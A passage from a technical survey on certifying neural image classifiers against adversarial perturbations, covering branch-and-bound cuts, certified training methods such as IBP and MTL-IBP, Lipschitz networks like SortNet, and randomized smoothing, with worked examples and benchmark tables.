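Branch and bound can also use cutting planes, or cuts, which are extra inequalities that remove part of the relaxed problem without removing any real solution. The joint inequality h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 from the previous section is an example. GCP-CROWN takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver and, as with splits, gives each a multiplier in the bound propagation. This works well on small networks, but on large ones the solver may run out of time before it produces any cuts.

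Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, obtain cuts from the search itself with a method called BICCOS. Once a branch is proved, no counterexample can have that branch's combination of states, so the verifier can exclude the combination everywhere else. In the two-input network, leaf 2 has the first neuron on and the second off. With the switches a1 and a2 from the mixed-integer encoding, the cut is

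a1 − a2 ≤ 0

which rules out only a1 = 1 with a2 = 0. As it stands, this cut is useless. The other leaves of the same tree already differ from leaf 2 in at least one state, so they satisfy it anyway.

BICCOS therefore tries to prove the branch again with fewer splits. If only the second neuron is off and the first is unsplit, the margin is at least 1.5 − (x1 + x2)/2, which is still never below 0.5. Splitting the first neuron was unnecessary, so the cut becomes a2 = 1. In a larger tree, every remaining branch could treat the second neuron as on without splitting it. BICCOS also grows several shallow trees before the main search, each starting with different neurons, and shares the cuts among them.

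Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on two benchmarks of large image classifiers, with between 14 and 32 million parameters. β-CROWN proved 119 and 135 properties. GCP-CROWN, which adds cuts from the mixed-integer solver, did no better, with 119 and 134. BICCOS proved 125 and 140, out of at most 168 and 157 that could be true. BICCOS gained more on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255. With 200 seconds per question, β-CROWN certified 47.5 percent of the images, GCP-CROWN 49 percent and BICCOS 54.5 percent. At most 65 percent could be robust, because attacks had succeeded on the rest, so BICCOS left about one image in ten undecided.

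## Training experiments: building networks that can be verified

The methods so far verify networks that are already trained. Certified training puts provable bounds into the training loss, so the network becomes easier to verify. Wong and Kolter did this with a linear relaxation in 2017. A year later, Gowal and colleagues got better results on most benchmarks with interval bounds, even though these are the loosest bounds in common use. Most later methods build on their approach.

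### A loss built from interval bounds

Ordinary training of a classifier minimises the cross-entropy loss. Written in terms of the margins m_j between the correct class and its rivals, the loss on one image is

loss = ln(1 + Σ_j exp(−m_j))

The loss falls when any margin rises. If a lower bound that holds on the whole box replaces each margin, the result is therefore an upper bound on the loss at every input in the box. Gowal and colleagues take these lower bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) and minimise

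L = κ · loss(margins at the original image) + (1 − κ) · loss(IBP bounds on the margins)

The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between fitting the data and proving robustness. Interval bound propagation (IBP) consists of matrix products and ReLUs, so backpropagation works for the robustness term too.

The two-input network from the first section shows how much the choice of loss matters. Its margin is 2.5 at the centre of the square, the true minimum over the square is 0.5, and the IBP lower bound is −1.5.

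| Training | Margin used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial, if the attack finds the worst input | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| On the IBP bound | −1.5 | 1.70 |

No input in the square has a loss above 0.47. The rest of the 1.70 comes from the loose bound, but training penalises it as if it were a real weakness.

At the start of training, interval bounds on a deep network are so loose that the second term would be far larger than the first. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. They then gradually lower κ to 0.5 or 0 and raise ε to the target radius or somewhat above it (10 percent above for CIFAR-10). In their CIFAR-10 runs of 100,000 steps, the first 5,000 were ordinary training and the transition took the next 50,000. The method did not work well without the gradual increase in ε.

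Even when ε is raised gradually, training can be fragile. When Morawiecki and colleagues raised ε 2.5 times as fast on MNIST, training failed to converge. In a CIFAR-10 run at ε = 4/255 with the original schedule, the network quickly learned to classify unperturbed images, but IBP could not certify a single test image for more than 100 passes through the training data. Adding the squared widths of the hidden intervals to the loss solved both problems. Shi and colleagues later shortened the schedule by choosing smaller initial weights and adding a penalty that controls how many neurons are on or off. Most methods now include both changes.

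On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error of 67.96 percent, or a certified accuracy of about 32 percent. The previous best certified accuracy was about 22 percent. The table gives their error rates as accuracies.

| Training | Standard | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.34% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 79.67% | 24.05% | No useful bound |
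| On an improved version of Wong and Kolter's bound | 28.97% | 21.86% | 20.79% |
| On IBP bounds | 49.49% | 34.77% | 32.04% |

Among the few architectures in this experiment, the IBP network did better under attack than the adversarially trained one, but Mądry and colleagues had reached more than 45 percent accuracy under PGD with a different architecture. At 2/255, IBP certified 50.02 percent of the images, less than the best published result for the linear relaxation, 53.89 percent.

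IBP training was also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with PGD and two minutes with the linear relaxation.

Interval bounds were almost exact on the finished networks, though they are useless on an ordinary one, so a better verifier was hardly needed. At 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.56 percent of the images, only half a percentage point less than the exact solver.

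### How training removes the looseness

A small change to the two-input network shows how this can happen. Suppose that training can adjust one number t, which sets how strongly the hidden neurons depend on x2:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + t·x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − t·x2)
m = 2.5 − h1 − h2

With t = 1 this is the original network. For every t from 0 to 1, the smallest margin on the square is 0.5, at (1, 0) for instance. But the inputs to both neurons lie in [−(1 + t), 1 + t], so the IBP bound on the margin is

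2.5 − 2(1 + t) = 0.5 − 2t

Training on this bound pushes t towards 0, where the margin becomes 2.5 − 2·ReLU(x1). IBP now puts x1 in [−1, 1], the ReLU in [0, 1] and the margin in [0.5, 2.5], which is its exact range. The worst case is the same as at t = 1, where the proof failed, but the proof now succeeds.

The drawback is that the network ignores x2. At the input (0, 1), its margin is 2.5, compared with 1.5 for the original network, so the two networks compute different functions. If x2 helped distinguish the classes, the network would lose accuracy to improve the bound, without becoming more robust. Adversarial training would not have this effect here, because an attack that finds the true worst case gives the same loss for every t.

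Linear relaxation gives a bound of 0.5 − t for the same network, so training on it penalizes the use of x2 only half as much. One would expect training on this tighter bound to lose less accuracy and produce better networks.

### The paradox of certified training

In practice the opposite often happens. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with five different relaxations at a radius of 0.3. To measure each relaxation's tightness, they used it to certify a network with ordinary training, plotted the share of images certified against the radius, and took the area under the curve.

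| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with IBP bounds on the hidden neurons | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons but tracks everything else algebraically, so that terms can cancel. Its bounds are provably at least as tight as IBP's on every network. For any weights, hBox therefore certifies every image that IBP does, and the best possible network for hBox must be at least as good as the best possible network for IBP. Since training with hBox gave a worse result, gradient descent must have failed to find the better weights.

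The pattern held on three other image collections, except that on a fully connected network for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, CROWN with IBP bounds certified slightly more than IBP (41.1 percent versus 40.4 percent). On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP certified 29.0 percent, and no other relaxation exceeded 24.3 percent.

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter bounds. One is that the bound can jump when a weight changes slightly. Take a network with one input x in [−1, 1], one weight w that training can adjust, and output

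y = 1 + ReLU(x + w)

The input to the ReLU lies in [w − 1, w + 1]. When w is slightly below 0, the negative part of this interval is longer, so CROWN uses 0 as the lower line and gets a lower bound of 1 on the output. When w is slightly above 0, the positive part is longer, so CROWN uses the line x + w, whose minimum is w − 1, and the bound on the output is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past zero, although the true minimum is 1 on both sides. The gradient doesn't reflect this drop because it only describes the slope at the current weight. Just beyond the drop, it points towards larger w, away from the better bound below zero. IBP gives the exact minimum of 1 on both sides.

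hBox has similar jumps where a neuron becomes stable, while the bounds from IBP and DeepZ are always continuous. DeepZ has the other problem, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ and examine how the output bound depends on δ. The IBP bound consists of straight pieces. In DeepZ and CROWN, each unstable ReLU introduces the ratio u/(u − l), and u and l themselves depend on δ. The ratios multiply from layer to layer, so the bound becomes a quotient of two polynomials. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the degree can be as high as 60,000. That is an upper limit and says little about a typical case, but such a function can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

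### Testing the explanation

A more direct test is to change one property on purpose, because it is easy to find an explanation that fits a table of five relaxations and three properties. Jovanović and colleagues made IBP looser by widening every interval by ω on each side before each ReLU. They also built versions in which the extra width jumps repeatedly between 0 and ω as the weights change. These versions are never looser than the continuous one, so if they train worse, the jumps are the cause. These are the certified shares for the MNIST network, averaged over four runs.

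| Extra width ω | No jumps | Few jumps | Many jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 24.9% |

Small jumps did no harm, and the benefit of tighter bounds outweighed the harm from a few large ones, but many large jumps ruined the training. This is good evidence that discontinuity can cause the failure, though it does not show how much of the gap between IBP and CROWN comes from discontinuity.

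The tighter relaxations were hard to repair. If CROWN always uses the slope 1, for example, the jump at w = 0 disappears, but a new one appears where a neuron becomes inactive for every input in the region. Removing both jumps makes the bound much looser. Jovanović and colleagues tried many such modifications, and none trained better networks than IBP.

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, left the relaxations alone and smoothed the loss. They replace the loss at weights θ by its average over random weights nearby:

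L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), where each entry of e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

The smoothed loss is infinitely differentiable. In the example with one weight, the sudden drop at w = 0 becomes a slope, so the gradient now indicates the direction of the better bound. σ must be chosen carefully, because too little noise leaves the bad local optima in place and too much removes the good ones.

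Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network, so Balauca and colleagues estimated its gradient. Their first method, PGPE, evaluates the loss at random pairs θ + e and θ − e, then moves θ in the directions that lowered the loss. Here are the certified accuracies for a small three-layer network, with and without PGPE. DeepPoly computes the same bounds as CROWN.

| Images and radius | IBP | DeepPoly | IBP with smoothing | DeepPoly with smoothing |
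|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, the tighter relaxation gives the better result in every row, as the optimisation account predicts. But part of the reversal comes from IBP doing worse with smoothing, because PGPE explores only a few directions at a time and is a weak optimiser. At the two larger radii, IBP without smoothing is still the best of the four. Smoothing even lowered DeepPoly's result at 8/255. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that unknown factors may also contribute to the paradox.

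Their second method averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but when the loss is discontinuous it may not give the gradient of the smoothed loss. On a somewhat larger CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, it raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 53.16 to 54.91 percent. IBP reached only 45.36 percent on that network, so the paradox was absent there even without smoothing. The paradox seems to depend on the architecture and the radius, and to be hardest to remove at large radii.

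The main obstacle to using tight bounds more widely is the computation they require. CNN7, the standard benchmark network for certified training, has seven layers and about 17 million parameters on CIFAR-10, and training it with DeepPoly is still too computationally demanding.

### Combining bounds with attacks

CROWN-IBP is an early compromise between speed and tightness. It bounds the hidden neurons with intervals, then makes a single backward CROWN pass from the margin to the input. The number of layer-by-layer steps grows linearly with the network's depth, rather than quadratically as in full CROWN. On the two-input network, intervals are exact for the inputs to the hidden neurons, so CROWN-IBP and CROWN both give a bound of −0.5.

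In its original form, CROWN-IBP starts training with its own bounds and gradually moves to plain IBP bounds. Its tighter bounds help at the start, when intervals are loosest, and the IBP loss used later is easier to optimize. This schedule can outperform pure IBP, but training on the CROWN-IBP bound alone usually does not.

More recent methods no longer require the training loss to be a true bound on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training uses the loss at an attack point, which can be below the worst case, and IBP training uses an upper bound that is often far above it. Values between the two may be closer to the worst-case loss.

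SABR runs an attack and then applies IBP to a small box containing the point it found. The small box lies inside the original box and has radius λε, where ε is the original radius and λ is between 0 and 1. On the two-input network, suppose the attack finds (1, 0) and λ is 0.1. The small box is then centred at (0.9, 0), and both hidden neurons have inputs between 0.7 and 1.1. IBP gives a margin of at least 2.5 − 2.2 = 0.3 on that box. For general λ, the lower bound is 0.5 − 2λ, which equals the true minimum at λ = 0 and the full IBP bound at λ = 1.

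CC-IBP mixes the margins themselves. It takes a share 1 − α of the margin at the attack point and a share α of the IBP bound, then computes the loss of the mixture. MTL-IBP computes the two losses first and mixes those:

L = (1 − α) · loss(attack point) + α · loss(IBP bound)

With α = 0.1 on the two-input network, CC-IBP uses a margin of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.3, the same margin as SABR, which gives a loss of 0.55. The MTL-IBP loss is 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 1.70 = 0.60. For the same α, the MTL-IBP loss can never be lower than the CC-IBP loss, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margin.

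De Palma describes all three losses as expressive, meaning that one parameter, α, moves them continuously from the attack loss to the bound loss. A small α keeps most of the accuracy of adversarial training and adds just enough pressure to make the network verifiable. In the example with t, only a tenth of the pressure on x2 remains at α = 0.1.

An intermediate loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss if the attack fails to find the worst-case input. The certificates remain valid because a separate, sound verifier checks the trained network. Verification takes more work, however, when interval bound propagation (IBP) has only a small share in the training loss. Interval bounds alone are then too loose, and the verifier usually needs branch and bound.

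### What certification costs in accuracy

Papers on these methods used different schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning, so their results were hard to compare. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) reimplemented the methods in one library and tuned each on the same network, CNN7. They also fixed errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values using statistics from the current batch of images. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

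| Training | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

Corrected code, a better training schedule, a stronger verifier and careful tuning together raised IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 by about three points over the published figure. At this radius, the methods that combine attacks with bounds still have clearly higher standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, all the methods except CROWN-IBP certify almost the same share of images, and the newer ones mainly gain a few points of standard accuracy.

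The same architecture reaches 91.27 percent standard accuracy with ordinary training. MTL-IBP therefore lowers standard accuracy by about 12 points at a radius of 2/255 and 37 points at 8/255. On MNIST the drop is less than one point, even at a radius of 0.3. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the drop is 12 points at a radius of only 1/255, and the network is certifiably robust on 27.73 percent of the images.

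Much of the loss in standard accuracy at 8/255 comes from making the network verifiable rather than from making it robust. With PGD training, CNN7 classified 78.71 percent of unperturbed images correctly and 35.93 percent under AutoAttack. The MTL-IBP network's proven minimum accuracy under attack is nearly the same, 35.41 percent, but its standard accuracy is 24 points lower. A better form of adversarial training reached 42.48 percent under attack, with standard accuracy as high as that of PGD training. Mao and colleagues could not certify any of the images they tried on either adversarially trained network.

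### Learning from a network that nobody can verify

De Palma tried to recover some of the lost accuracy with knowledge distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is an adversarially trained CNN7. The student has the same architecture and trains with CC-IBP plus a term that keeps its features, the values from which the last layer computes the logits, close to the teacher's.

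The extra term also accounts for the perturbation. For each feature, it combines the student's value under attack and its IBP bounds into an interval, using the same α as the CC-IBP loss. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value on the unperturbed image to the farther end of this interval. If the interval is [0.2, 0.8] and the teacher's value is 0.4, the farther end is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.16. Training can reduce the penalty by moving the interval towards the teacher's value or by narrowing it, and a narrower interval makes the network easier to verify.

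De Palma calls the combination CC-Dist and compared it with CC-IBP over six runs each.

| Images and radius | Method | Standard | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
| | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% |
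| | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |

The gains are modest, but at the two smaller radii they exceed the variation between runs on all three measures. At 8/255, only the gain in standard accuracy exceeds it. The certified figures also vary between research groups. Melis and colleagues trained a network with De Palma's method at 2/255 and certified 59.80 percent, more than four points below De Palma's own average. Differences in tuning, or in the verifier and its time limit, might explain this.

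At 2/255, the teacher was more accurate than its student, but the verifier certified far fewer images for it. The teacher classified 88.23 percent of unperturbed images correctly and 73.26 percent under AutoAttack, against 81.55 and 70.71 percent for the student. With up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier certified 1.2 percent of the first 500 test images for the teacher and 64.4 percent for the student.

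For roughly 72 percent of the images, the teacher has neither a known adversarial example nor a certificate. The teacher may still be robust on these images, but the verifier runs out of time because adversarial training does not tighten the bounds, which leaves too many unstable neurons to split. On TinyImageNet, where the radius is only 1/255, the same kind of teacher had a certified accuracy of 17.4 percent.

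The student's success is indirect evidence that the teacher's features are robust, since teachers without adversarial training produced worse students. But it doesn't prove that the teacher is robust on any particular image. Somebody who needs a guarantee has to use the student, even though the teacher may well be more robust.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

Each figure so far describes one setting of a method. Changing α or λ trades standard accuracy against certified accuracy, so comparing one setting of each method can favour the method whose setting happened to suit the comparison. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. A network belongs to a method's front if no other network trained with that method is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

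An automatic search for the fronts varied the learning rate, the schedules, the attack strength and each method's own parameters, with 300 training runs for each method on each benchmark. Relaxations that need little compute guided the search, and α,β-CROWN then verified the best networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Nearly all the published results were worse than some network on the new fronts. CROWN-IBP gained almost six points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 over the best earlier results. One reason is that later researchers had dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified one, which Gowal and colleagues had used from the start. The search restored this shift for both IBP and CROWN-IBP, and it had a large effect.

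At a radius of 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP still beat the older methods. SABR gives the highest standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP gives the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255, all four methods contribute networks to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP are the best choices for higher standard accuracy, though all the differences are small. Much of the apparent progress at this radius had come from comparing well-tuned new methods with poorly tuned old ones.

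In most of the literature, including CTBench, researchers choose their settings by looking at results on the test images and then report accuracy on those same images. Some settings do well there by luck, so the reported accuracy is too high. Kaulen and colleagues followed this practice in their main comparison but repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The resulting fronts were worse at every point. Part of the drop could have another cause, since setting images aside may leave fewer for training. Tuning on test images does not affect the certificates, but the certified share of new images is probably lower than the published figures.

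Kaulen and colleagues also found that cutting the verification time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the fronts unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced the total time from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend aiming for networks that are quick to verify rather than running longer searches to certify a few more images.

The slow progress at large radii remains unexplained. Over eight years, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has risen from about 50 percent with the original IBP training to about 64 percent, but at 8/255 it has risen only from 32 to about 35 percent. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius, because networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant do better there. Baader and colleagues proved that ReLU networks with almost exact interval bounds exist for any continuous function, so such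 a limit would have to come from the networks' size or the difficulty of finding them by training.

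## Certificates from Lipschitz limits and random noise

The networks that beat ReLU classifiers at 8/255 are built to limit how fast their outputs can change, instead of relying on bound propagation. The margin at an image then directly gives a radius within which the class cannot change. Randomized smoothing, the other main alternative, classifies many noisy copies of an image and certifies the majority vote.

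### From a margin to a radius

Suppose a network has a positive margin m at an input, and the margin function has Lipschitz constant L. At distance r from the input, the margin is at least m − L·r. This bound is positive whenever r is below m/L, so m/L is a certified radius.

Usually the known constant L applies to the whole vector of logits. One logit can then rise while another falls, so the margin can change faster than L, and the radius shrinks to

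m / (√2·L) for straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm)
m / (2L) for the largest change to any coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm)

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that such a certificate takes a single forward pass.

The strength of the certificate depends on how small a value of L one can prove. For the two-input network, the straight-line constant of 2 gave an inconclusive bound of about −0.33 on the square. The ℓ∞ norm suits a square better. The margin's true constant in that norm is also 2, which would give the exact bound, 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. But multiplying the layers' constants gives 4, because each hidden neuron can change by 2 when both inputs move by 1, and the margin adds two such neurons. The bound is then 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, the same as from interval arithmetic.

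### Networks with a known constant

The Lipschitz product for AlexNet was useless because the directions that its layers stretch most need not align. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector. A network that combines them with activations whose Lipschitz constant is 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 at any depth.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to get such matrices:

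- A penalty in the loss pulls each weight matrix W towards an orthogonal one. It rarely gets all the way there, so the limit is not strict.
- The network computes W from an unrestricted matrix θ with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result, such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ). Training adjusts θ in the usual way.
- The optimiser moves W only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

Training must also produce large margins, since a network with Lipschitz constant 1 certifies a radius ε only where its margin exceeds √2·ε. But a large margin doesn't guarantee robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is also bounded. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, which a perturbation of size about 0.07 reduced to zero. A network with constant 1 certified a radius of about 0.24 around the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

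### Sorting instead of summing

Orthogonal matrices preserve straight-line distance, but most of the results so far concern boxes, which are balls in the ℓ∞ norm. In that norm, a layer has Lipschitz constant at most 1 if the absolute values of each neuron's weights sum to at most 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove that networks built from such layers fail at very simple tasks.

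Suppose a classifier receives d inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct class is "yes" if at least one of them is 1. A classifier that checks whether the largest input exceeds 1/2 is robust at every radius below 1/2. A neuron that weights all inputs equally can give each a weight of only 1/d, so changing one input from 0 to 1 raises its output by just 1/d. With the threshold halfway between 0 and 1/d, the radius is 1/(2d). Zhang and colleagues prove that extra layers, extra neurons or a different activation function cannot raise the certified radius above this value. For 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, this limit is about 0.00016.

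Their solution, SortNet, sorts the inputs before weighting them. If no input changes by more than ε, the largest cannot change by more than ε either, nor can the second largest, and so on. A SortNet neuron can therefore compute

w · sort(|x + b|), where the absolute values of the weights w add up to at most 1

and its constant is still at most 1. If all the weight is on the first sorted entry, the neuron outputs a maximum, which is what the "at least one" task needs.

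A maximum also fixes the bound for the two-input network, whose margin one can rewrite as

m = 2.5 − 2·max(0, x1, (x1 + |x2|)/2)

If no input changes by more than ε, none of the three entries does either, and neither does their maximum. The constant calculated layer by layer is now 2 instead of 4, and the bound on the square is exactly 0.5. The function is the same as before, but computing it this way makes the proof succeed.

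Sorting at every neuron would make training slow. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by choosing weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ from one sorted entry to the next. For non-negative entries, the weighted sum then equals the average maximum when each entry is set to zero with probability ρ, so one such random maximum can replace the sort during training.

### SortNet against ReLU networks

De Palma compared published results in February 2026. The table shows SortNet beside CC-Dist, which is De Palma's own method and was the best for ReLU networks in that comparison.

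| Images and radius | SortNet, standard | SortNet, certified | CC-Dist, standard | CC-Dist, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% | 56.94% | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% | 18.18% | 43.78% | 27.88% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 14.79% | 9.54% | 28.17% | 13.96% |

SortNet leads only at 8/255, where it certifies almost five points more at about the same standard accuracy. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) raised its certified accuracy there to 41.78 percent by adding ten million images from a generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. With one million images, it reached 41.76 percent. The ReLU networks in the table were trained without such extra data.

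The theorem about the "at least one" task explains why SortNet beats earlier Lipschitz networks, but not why it beats ReLU networks, whose weights have no such limit. One likely reason is that SortNet has the maximum built in, whereas Baader, Müller and colleagues proved that interval bounds on a ReLU network cannot be exact even for the larger of two numbers. This matters more at large radii, where training has to rely more heavily on interval bounds. De Palma weighted them at 1 percent in the CC-IBP loss at 2/255 and 50 percent at 8/255. At the smaller radius, branch and bound can make up for loose bounds, and the restrictions on SortNet's neurons probably hurt more than they help. The results in the table are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

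### Lipschitz networks on large photographs

Lipschitz networks now work on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, when perturbations are measured by straight-line distance. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with up to two billion parameters. Each block combines orthogonal matrices, absolute values and a step that shifts some of the channels by one position. The shifts replace convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

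At a radius of 36/255, their largest network had a standard accuracy of 57.0 percent and a certified accuracy of 41.2 percent. The certified accuracy was only half a percentage point above the best earlier result, although the earlier network was trained with artificial pictures and this one was not. At a radius of 1, a separately trained network had a standard accuracy of 41.0 percent and raised certified accuracy from the previous 14.2 percent to 22.4 percent.

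These radii are not comparable with the box radii in the table above. A straight-line radius of 1 allows one colour value to change by 255 steps, or 1,000 values to change by 8 steps each. A radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 steps, or 1,000 values to change by about one step each.

Certification by Lipschitz constant does not extend to ordinary transformers, the architecture behind language models and many image classifiers. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so no finite Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, even a modified one, certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

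### A vote among noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier from any base classifier. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that the base classifier returns most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every input value.

Suppose there are two classes, and the base classifier returns the first with probability p, which is above 1/2. The smoothed classifier then returns that class everywhere within the straight-line distance

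R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. For the same σ and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

To see where the formula comes from, picture the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. An attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud in some direction. The move does most harm if all the inputs that the base classifier gets wrong lie ahead, behind a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. A share p of the cloud is on the near side, so the boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre. The vote changes only when the centre reaches it. Any other base classifier with the same p loses votes no faster, so the radius holds for all of them. With more than two classes, where the top class has probability p_A and the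 runner-up p_B, it becomes

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz limit. Brau and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base classifier. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by this constant gives the two-class radius again.

With σ = 0.5, the two-input network classifies noisy copies of (0, 0) correctly with probability 0.9936. This gives a certified radius of about 1.245, just under the 1.25 at which the original network first fails.

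### Why the guarantee is statistical

The probability p was easy to calculate with two inputs, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to estimate a lower bound on p, which has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. If the network assigns 99,000 of the 100,000 copies to that class, the lower bound is about 0.989 rather than the observed 0.99, and for σ = 0.5 the radius falls from 1.163 to 1.145.

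Even a unanimous vote shows only that p is at least 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but also obscures more of the image. The base classifier has to be trained on noisy images, since one trained only on clean images may misclassify them.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. A prediction without a radius needs fewer noisy copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100. With 100 copies, the procedure had too few votes to identify a winner for 12 percent of the photographs, so it abstained on them. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 percent. An attacker cannot change the true winner within the certified radius, but can bring the vote so close to a tie that the procedure may abstain.

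In return, smoothing works with base classifiers of any size and design. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 37 percent of 500 ImageNet photographs at a radius of 1, with 57 percent standard accuracy. Seven years later, *LipNeXt* certified only 22.4 percent at the same radius. Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate is too high where security is critical. They add that smoothing needs thousands of forward passes per image, which has kept most tests of it to 1,000 images or fewer.

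### What each certificate covers

The largest box that fits in a ball of radius R has radius R/√d, where d is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the ball of radius 1.16 from the example covers a box of radius about 5.3/255. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the same ball covers a box of radius less than 0.8/255, and a box of radius 8/255 would need a ball of radius 12. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that this limit comes from smoothing itself and not just from converting a ball to a box. As d grows, the useful box radius must shrink at least as fast as 1/√d.

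| | Bound propagation | Lipschitz networks | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network certified | The original | The original, if built for the purpose | The noisy vote |
| Usual norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2, or ℓ∞ for SortNet | ℓ2 |
| Guarantee | Deterministic | Deterministic | Statistical, for example 99.9% confidence |
| Cost of a prediction | One pass | One pass | 100 passes or more |
| Cost of a certificate | From about two passes to many minutes | No extra pass | About 100,000 passes |

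In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off, in which Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than smoothing but support fewer architectures and often certify smaller radii.

A Lipschitz network gives a radius with every prediction, but Cullen and colleagues warn against using small radii to detect attacks, since an image that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate too. Its radius describes the distance from the altered image to the nearest change of class, which may be a change back to the correct one. They also argue that users should keep certificates secret, because an attacker can use a radius to work out where not to search.

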